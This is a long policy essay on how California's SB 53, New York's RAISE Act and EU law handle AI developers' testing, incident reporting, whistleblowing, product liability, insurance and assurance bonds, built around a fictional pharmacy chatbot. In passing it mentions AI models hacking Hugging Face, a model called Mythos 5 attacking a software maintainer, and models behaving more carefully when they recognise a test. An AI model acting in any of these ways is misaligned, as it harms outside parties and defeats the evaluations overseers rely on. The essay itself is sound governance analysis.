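A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and use independent evaluators in many cases. Most leading American developers signed the Code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

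| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU), most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Must the developer test? | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
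| Can the government inspect the model? | The law gives no such power | The law gives no such power | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

There is little public evidence yet on how well developers comply. California's first annual incident summary is not due until 2027, and New York's is not due until 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. It also lists basic questions that California still has to settle, including how detailed the frameworks should be. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

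### Records, and what a court may assume without them

A developer can more easily lie about its tests if it keeps no records of them. SB 53 requires developers that black out parts of a published document to keep the full version for five years. The AI Act goes further by requiring "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions, to log events automatically. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into other regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

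Courts can penalize a party that fails to keep or produce records by allowing an adverse inference, the assumption that the missing evidence would have hurt that party. American federal courts use this sparingly for electronic records. Since 2015, a judge has been able to tell jurors to make that assumption only if the company lost the records on purpose to keep them from the other side. If the company was merely careless, the judge can order milder remedies.

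A rule against destroying evidence can penalize a secretive developer that deletes its test results when it expects a lawsuit, but not an incurious developer that never had any results to delete. A law requiring every developer to run certain tests and record the results would close this gap, because a missing record would itself be a violation. Courts could then presume that the missing results were unfavorable unless the developer gave a credible explanation, such as a documented server failure. This exception would protect diligent developers that lost records by accident. The EU's new product liability law uses presumptions in a similar way.

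A company can log everything and still miss a problem. Anthropic had the evidence of its January break-in for months before anyone noticed it. For the pharmacy's chatbot, a useful log would include the customer's message, the answer, the model version and the settings, in a form that staff can search. Because the log would also contain private medical information, the pharmacy should limit who can read it and how long to keep it.

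### Independent access

An outsider who can test the model doesn't have to trust anyone's records. Suppose a developer says that at most 0.1% of its model's answers about risky drug combinations are dangerous. An auditor grades the model's answers to 300 new questions and plans to investigate further if at least two are dangerous.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance that the auditor finds at least two |
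|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

The auditor will almost always catch a secretive developer whose true rate is 2%, and will seldom flag one whose claim is accurate. The auditor also learns roughly what the incurious developer would have found by testing. The audit works only if its questions are new to the developer and resemble what customers ask. It won't show whether the model recognises the audit, so the diligent developer's uncertainty remains.

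The EU has the strongest powers of access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a spokesman said the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They can't examine every model closely, so developers may reasonably expect to escape a thorough inspection.

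An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, leaving the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Legislators dropped the requirement from the final version. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a campaign group that favours stricter rules, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026 California adopted laws that set standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These standards could make it harder for a company to pass off a friendly review as an audit.

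Governments can also make it safer for researchers to test models without the developer's permission. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning legal protection for people who follow agreed rules. A researcher who followed those rules could, for instance, ask a chatbot thousands of questions about medicines without fear of being sued for breaking its terms of use.

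### Incident reports

An incident report starts from what happened, so it can reveal a problem the developer never tested for. In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. In New York they will have 72 hours, counted from when they decide that an incident has occurred or from when they learn enough to reasonably believe one has. New York's wording is stricter on incurious developers, because they can't delay a report by postponing that decision. But the 72 hours still don't begin if nobody at the company learns the facts.

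The threshold for reporting matters more than the deadline. California said that the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but it requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

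Incident reports can also expose dangers at companies that didn't file them, as OpenAI's disclosure did at Anthropic. A reporting threshold that excludes near misses loses much of that benefit. But if legislators set the threshold too low, developers will report thousands of trivial errors and officials may overlook the serious ones. One solution is to require a short, standard form for near misses and a full investigation only for the worst cases.

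Both states keep individual incident reports confidential and publish anonymised summaries. Confidentiality encourages candour, but the public may not be able to tell whether ten incidents came from one careless developer or from ten careful ones. The summaries would be more informative if they also included how much people used the models.

### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 and RAISE both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception protects a diligent developer that turns out to be wrong, but it may not protect one that says "nobody can know" without having investigated. A court could find that statement unreasonable even if it was sincere.

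Whether the threat works depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Suppose that hiding a bad result is worth $50 million to the secretive developer. Considering only the fine, it gains by lying unless

chance of being caught × fine > $50 million

If a lie is worth $50 million to a company, a single fine of up to $1 million under California's SB 53 or $3 million in New York can't deter it, even if discovery is certain. A European fine of 3% would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, so a chance of discovery above one in twelve would be enough. Bad publicity adds to the deterrent everywhere, and one lie may lead to several violations. But in both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates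 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

Heavy penalties for false statements can also discourage useful ones. Nobody can show that "our model may behave unexpectedly" is false, so lawyers will prefer it to "our model gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in a thousand". Penalties work best when another rule requires developers to be specific.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know that the secretive developer has a bad result or that the incurious developer cancelled a test. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

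The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. 高 reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

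A dismissal can be hard to judge from outside. Suppose an employee of the secretive developer tells an outside evaluator about the bad result. The developer dismisses her for mishandling sensitive information, and she replies that talking to the evaluator was part of her job.

The public couldn't tell which account was right without seeing what she had shared and what the developer's policies allowed. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks sensitive information, even to a trusted organisation. But an outside evaluator depends on frank conversations with employees, who may become more guarded after a dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

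SB 53 might not protect such a conversation. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add evaluators who have agreed to keep information confidential. That would protect an employee's warning without assuming it was correct, so the diligent developer could still defend its work.

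### Combining the rules

| Rule | Secretive developer | Incurious developer | Diligent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Stays hidden | Stays hidden | Free to explain what it doesn't know |
| Duty to disclose what is known | Breaks the law, but someone has to find out | Has nothing to disclose | Safe |
| Duty to test and report | Has to submit the result or falsify it | Exposed | Safe, unless the rule demands certainty |
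| Logs and adverse inference | Exposed if it destroys records | Exposed only if it had a duty to create them | Safe, if it can explain an accidental loss |
| Independent access | Usually exposed | Usually exposed | Mostly safe, with a small risk of a false alarm |
| Incident reports | Exposed after harm | Exposed after harm | Has to report too, but can show its tests |
| Penalties for false statements | Exposed if someone finds the evidence | Exposed if a court finds its claim unreasonable | Safe, if the law excuses reasonable mistakes |
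| Whistleblower protection | Exposed if an employee speaks | Exposed if an employee knows of a cancelled test | Safe, if somebody checks the complaint |

A duty to test comes closest to working on its own, but a secretive developer could run the required tests and falsify the results. Independent access makes falsifying them risky. A government with little money could therefore start with a short list of required tests and occasional inspections of randomly chosen developers. It would still need incident reports, because there will be some dangers that nobody thought to test for.

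### A statement of uncertainty that someone can check

All these rules work better if a developer has to say precisely what it doesn't know. A checkable statement gives the question, the tests run, the sample size, and the resulting bound. It also includes what the developer did not test and why, the cost of learning more, and who may verify the answers. The pharmacy might publish the following statement, whose details are all fictional.

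| Part | The pharmacy's answer |
|---|---|
| Question | When customers ask about two medicines that are dangerous together, how often does the chatbot suggest that the combination is safe? |
| Tests run | In November 2026 we put real questions from the previous six months to version 4.2, with its normal settings. We chose them at random, one per customer, and pharmacists graded the answers. |
| Sample size | 9,000 questions in English and Spanish, with two dangerous answers. We also planted 100 dangerous answers to check the graders, who caught 90. |
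| Resulting bound | Our best estimate is 0.025%. With 95% confidence, the rate is below about 0.078%. For 300,000 such questions a year, that means about 75 dangerous answers and probably no more than 230. |
| Not tested, and why | Polish and Vietnamese, because we had no qualified graders. Conversations of more than ten messages, because grading them takes too long. Whether the model is more careful when it recognises a test, because we know of no reliable method. |
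| Cost of learning more | About $15,000 for the two languages and $60,000 for long conversations. We can't put a price on the question about recognising tests. |
| Who may verify | The state pharmacy regulator, and auditors it appoints, may read the logs with names removed, regrade the answers and ask new questions. |

The bound extends the 3/*n* rule for clean tests. When testers find two failures instead of none, the 3 becomes about 6.3. The graders caught only 90% of the planted errors, so the pharmacy also divides by 0.9:

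6.3 / (9,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.00078, or 0.078%

The secretive developer couldn't complete this form without inventing dated tests and results, which an auditor or employee could contradict. The incurious developer would have to enter "none" under tests and justify not paying for them. Grading 9,000 answers at $3 each would cost $27,000. The diligent developer could fill in every row, because "we know of no reliable method" is an acceptable answer if it is true and specific. An expert who knew of a method could reply with it.

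A weakness of the form is that a company may choose an easy question. The pharmacy could report how often its chatbot gets opening hours wrong and leave out its errors about medicines. Regulators, or the pharmacies that buy a model, should therefore choose at least some of the questions. The company should also have to update the form whenever it changes the model or the model's instructions.

### Objections

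A large developer could easily afford a $27,000 bill, but a small pharmacy might struggle to pay it. Under REACH, companies that register the same chemical have to share data from animal tests and can split the cost. Pharmacies that use the same model could similarly share most of the tests and check separately only what they had changed. Exempting small companies would be simpler, but their customers could also take the wrong medicines.

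Trade secrets are a weak objection to this form, which reveals error rates and testing methods but not how to build the model. They are a better reason for withholding parts of a full risk assessment. SB 53 allows developers to black out secrets if they describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The secretive developer could abuse this, so someone with access to the full version should check a sample of the redactions.

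The row on what the company has not tested could help attackers. Disclosing that nobody has checked the chatbot's Polish does little harm, since people rarely want to trick a chatbot into putting them in danger. But it would be reckless to tell the public that a model's safeguards against biological weapons are untested in Polish. For dangers of that kind, the developer should give the details to a regulator and publish only a general result.

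Lawsuits are the hardest problem. If the pharmacy publishes an estimate of 75 dangerous answers a year, an injured customer's lawyer will quote it. The incurious developer has published no such figure, so disclosure can leave the more honest company worse off. One remedy is a safe harbour, which limits how much a disclosure can hurt the company that made it.

Aviation has long protected individuals who report their own mistakes. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator later finds them at fault. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. American courts apply a related principle to companies. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company had been negligent.

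Kierans and colleagues suggest a larger incentive, based on a 1957 American law that limits what nuclear operators pay after an accident. They argue that capping AI developers' liability could encourage them to adopt rigorous safety standards and document their work. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do, and somebody still has to pay the costs above the cap.

A safe harbour that covered every disclosure would fail the four-developer test. The secretive developer could gain protection by publishing a vague warning, and the candid developer could gain it by announcing its 2% error rate, then fix nothing and keep selling. A narrower version would protect a company from extra punishment for knowing about a danger, but only if it had published an accurate, checkable statement before the harm occurred and taken reasonable steps to reduce the danger. Injured customers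 could still claim compensation. The diligent developer would qualify, as would the candid one once it began fixing its model, but the incurious developer would have to run tests first.

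## Who should bear the loss when a danger could not have been known?

Suppose the pharmacy has done everything one could ask of it, including testing its chatbot, publishing the error rate and listing what it could not find out. Then the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice because of a fault that no existing test would have revealed, and she spends a month in hospital. Nobody hid anything or was careless, but she bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else.

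### Negligence or strict liability?

Under negligence, the customer usually bears the loss, because a company that took reasonable care owes her nothing. Under strict liability, the pharmacy pays. Its ignorance matters little, because she doesn't have to show that it knew or should have known of the danger. She still has to prove that the chatbot's advice caused her illness.

One argument for strict liability is that a company can spread the loss. If ten customers a year each suffer $50,000 of harm and the chatbot has a million users, the pharmacy can cover the cost by charging each user 50 cents a year. But health insurance or a public fund could also spread the loss, so this argument doesn't settle who should pay. A better argument is that the pharmacy decides whether to offer the chatbot and how much to spend on testing it, while the customer can do almost nothing about either.

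The main argument against strict liability is that it can keep useful products off the market. A developer that must pay for all the harm its product causes will weigh that harm against its own income, not against the benefit to everyone. Suppose two chatbots will each cause $40 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent.

| | Medical chatbot | Diet chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, including the developer's income | $100 million | $35 million |
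| Developer's income | $30 million | $30 million |
| Total benefit minus harm | $60 million | −$5 million |
| Under negligence, the developer | Releases it | Releases it |
| Under strict liability, the developer | Doesn't release it | Doesn't release it |

Strict liability keeps the medical chatbot off the market, even though that chatbot would have done far more good than harm. Under negligence, the company can sell the diet chatbot despite its doing more harm than good, because courts usually ask how carefully a company acted and seldom whether it should have sold the product at all. Which mistake is more common depends on how much of a product's benefit its developer can turn into income, and nobody has good figures on that for general-purpose AI.

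In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives a qualified defence of negligence, partly on the ground that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. But Ramakrishnan would change the rule for the worst cases. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could go before a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. If Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer had succeeded, this change would have helped the maintainer. It would also bring negligence quite close to strict liability in the cases where developers most often say that nobody could have predicted what happened.

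The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

Small developers complicate both sides of the argument. A start-up with $2 million can't pay a $10 million judgment, so its victim goes mostly uncompensated, and the start-up has too little reason to worry about harms larger than its own assets. If the law makes it buy insurance, the premium may put it out of business.

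### The EU's new product liability law

Europe has had a form of strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether the rules covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a customer's phone or on a distant server. An AI developer counts as the software's manufacturer, as does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's software. The pharmacy's customer could therefore sue the pharmacy, the developer of a defective model inside the chatbot, or both.

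A directive is an EU law that each member country has to write into its own statutes, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. The original text applied to products sold after that date and the old rules to products sold before it, so neither covered products released on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by applying the new rules to products sold after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but a chatbot released in 2025 will count as a new product if its developer later substantially changes it with an update.

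The customer must show that the chatbot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A warning that chatbots make mistakes won't make a defective one safe, so the disclaimers that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would help less here. The directive's preamble also addresses claims that a danger was unknowable, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

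The pharmacy might argue that its chatbot supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot differs because the software itself composes the advice. Courts are unlikely to let every chatbot maker avoid liability this way, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

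#### What happens when the company holds the evidence

As Wagner objected, strict liability does little for a victim who can't prove her case without the company's files. The directive tries to solve this in several steps.

The customer first presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the chat log and her hospital records. The court can then order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand, while protecting its trade secrets. If the pharmacy doesn't comply, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. It must also do so if she shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

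A case can be too complicated to prove even after the company hands over everything. If technical complexity causes the customer "excessive difficulties", she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her illness, and the court presumes the rest. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

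Saying that nobody can explain a model may help the developer in an American negligence case. In a European product case it helps the customer, because a developer that says this in court has more or less conceded that the customer faces excessive difficulties in proving her case.

The presumption for withheld evidence still doesn't help a customer harmed by an incurious developer's product, because that developer has no test results to withhold. The customer would have to rely on the rule about complexity or show that the developer skipped a test that safety law required.

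### The defence for undiscoverable defects

The development-risk defence lets a manufacturer escape liability for a defective product if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). A British statute excused a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission objected that this compared producers with one another, which would bring negligence back into a strict liability law. The judges held that the test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence, whatever the industry usually does and whatever the producer actually knew. But that knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General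 Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find. Britain won because, according to the summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, another provision of its law governed how courts had to interpret the statute.

The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) is even closer to AI. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to show which bags were infected. The judge rejected the defence because, once a danger is known, it doesn't matter that nobody can tell which items have it. A developer that knows its chatbot will sometimes give dangerous advice, but can't tell which answers will be dangerous, is in much the same position as the blood service.

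The table compares how the defence and negligence treat each of the five reasons a company might not have known about a danger. The entries for the directive are an interpretation of its text, since no court has applied it to AI yet.

| Why the company did not know | Negligence | Development-risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could predict the exact answer | Little help if this kind of harm was foreseeable | Little help if the danger itself was known |
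| Beyond current science | Usually succeeds | Succeeds, where national law allows the defence |
| Too expensive to find out | May succeed | Probably fails, because the text asks whether the defect could be discovered and doesn't mention cost |
| Somebody else knew | Depends on what the company should have asked | Fails if the knowledge was accessible |
| Nobody looked | Fails if a careful company would have looked | Fails if looking would have revealed the defect |

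The most important difference is in the row about cost. It might be unreasonable to expect a careful pharmacy to grade thirty million conversations, but doing so would reveal a one-in-ten-million error. An awkward consequence of the row about other people's knowledge is that one company's secrecy could protect its competitors. If an AI laboratory discovers a flaw common to all language models and keeps it secret, the others can argue that the knowledge was not accessible to them.

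A developer also has to keep following the research after release. The defence depends on what was discoverable while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send out updates keeps that control.

The defence is in tension with the preamble's sentence about unexpected behaviour. When a model fails in a way no researcher had imagined, its developer will describe the defect as this particular failure, which was undiscoverable. The customer will describe it as a tendency to fail unpredictably, which every developer knows about. Courts will have to choose between these descriptions, as the Florida judges did when they asked about a general "zone of risk" instead of one trench and one cable. Always accepting the customer's description would leave little of the defence for AI, while always accepting the developer's would leave the preamble's sentence with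 no effect.

Member countries may exclude the defence, within limits. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). For ordinary injuries from AI products, Finland's rule seems fairer. Even if the company is as blameless as the person injured, it chose to release the product and can build the cost of injuries into its price. Finland's rule also avoids disputes over what could have been known. The case for keeping the defence is better where one undiscovered flaw could injure so many people that no company could build the cost into its price.

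### Who has adopted the rules, and whom they leave out

By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had put the directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, but that Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. So at least four of the 27 countries had their laws in place five days before the deadline. Where a country is late, an injured customer generally can't use the directive itself against a private company and has to sue under the older national law.

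The national versions also differ. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for customers to benefit from the presumption. Since the directive is supposed to set the same level of protection everywhere, courts may have to decide whether Finland and Sweden were allowed to make this change.

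Even where it is fully in force, the directive covers individuals only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It wouldn't cover Jake Moffatt's lost bereavement discount, or the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen unless the story made him ill. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will likewise be liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

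A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases by making it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over other kinds of harm from AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators fine companies and restrict their products, which doesn't compensate victims.

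Van Sparrentak also wants a liability law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The directive may not apply if a model breaks into a stranger's computer during a laboratory test before release.

### What does it mean when insurers refuse?

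An insurer that covers a chatbot's mistakes has to set a price for that cover, and it loses money if the price is too low. If it charges a pharmacy $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover, it presumably thinks a full payout in any given year is less than 2% likely. A company with such a policy would find it hard to argue that nobody could estimate the risk.

Recently, though, some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI losses. WR Berkley proposed excluding claims that result from any use of AI, and AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Such exclusions are usually close to absolute, but they are not yet standard and companies can still avoid them fairly easily, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite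 Risk Of AI Failures*.

When insurers refuse to cover AI, that doesn't prove its dangers are unknowable, because insurers also turn down risks they understand well. Suppose 10,000 pharmacies use chatbots, and each pharmacy has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the chatbots fail independently, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, almost always between 70 and 130, so a reserve of $130 million will nearly always be enough. Now suppose that all the pharmacies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a bad update makes every chatbot fail at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe $10 billion about one year in 100 and nothing the rest of the time.

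The insurer knows the probability exactly in both cases, but only the second could ruin it. The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims.

The terms of a refusal can help show why an insurer is refusing. An insurer worried only about a shared failure could cover each pharmacy's isolated mistakes and cap its total payout for any single faulty model. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would rule out isolated mistakes too, which suggests that it either can't price them or doesn't think covering them is worthwhile. Even if the insurer can't price the risk, the developer may know more about it, since it may have test results that the insurer has never seen.

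CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends two remedies. Licensed outside verifiers would give insurers information they lack, and a federal backstop, modelled on American nuclear law, would cover correlated catastrophes too large for private insurers. But if taxpayers cover the largest losses regardless of what a developer has done to understand them, the developer has less reason to find out how large they could be.

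### A bond against the worst case

Liability and insurance leave other people bearing most of the uncertainty until something goes wrong. In 1990 the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed making companies bear it from the start. Before beginning a project that might damage the environment, a company would deposit an assurance bond equal to the cost of the worst damage that experts considered credible. It would get money back as it showed that the worst case was smaller than estimated or had not happened, and the bond would cover any damage.

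Suppose an AI developer has to post a $50 million bond against the worst credible loss from a new agent. A test costing $1 million then shows that the worst case is only $10 million, so the developer gets $40 million back. If the bond earns nothing and the developer can earn 6% on that money elsewhere, the test is worth $2.4 million a year and pays for itself in five months. If the bond earned 4%, the gain would be only $800,000 a year and the test would take 15 months to pay off.

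A bad result costs the developer only the price of the test, because the bond is already set for the worst case. Over one year the test is worth running if the chance of a good result is above 42%, and over five years if it is above about 8%. This reverses the incentive to stay ignorant that Wagner described. The bond is the same whether or not the developer's uncertainty is honest, so a diligent developer that faces a genuine epistemic limit also loses $3 million a year in earnings on the full bond. That is hard on the developer, but otherwise the people exposed to its agent would bear the uncertainty without compensation.

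The scheme depends on who sets the worst-case figure. A developer would choose a low one. A regulator may choose one that is too high, since the public will blame it for a disaster it underestimated but hardly notice a product that never appeared. However, a figure that is too low discourages testing more than one that is too high. If the bond starts at $10 million and the developer suspects that the true worst case is $50 million, a test can only cost it money, so it does better not to find out. The regulator should therefore start with a high figure for each type of product, publish its reasons and leave it to the developer to prove that a lower figure is justified.

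The developer could also manipulate the proof by quietly running several tests and reporting only a favourable result. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a small worst case, running ten gives the developer a 65% chance of at least one result it can use. Registering each test in advance or letting an outsider run it would prevent this, but neither would help if the model behaved better because it detected the test. Companies may also lobby to replace the money with a promise to pay. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee the cost of restoring mined land with only their own finances as backing, and several of those companies then went bankrupt.

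Small developers would struggle to deposit $50 million. They could pay a bank or an insurer to guarantee the bond, but then they would again face insurers who won't cover AI. No company could post a bond large enough to cover a pandemic, so requiring one would amount to a ban. Bonds suit harms that are serious but limited, such as an agent damaging other companies' systems, where experts can at least debate a dollar figure for the worst case.
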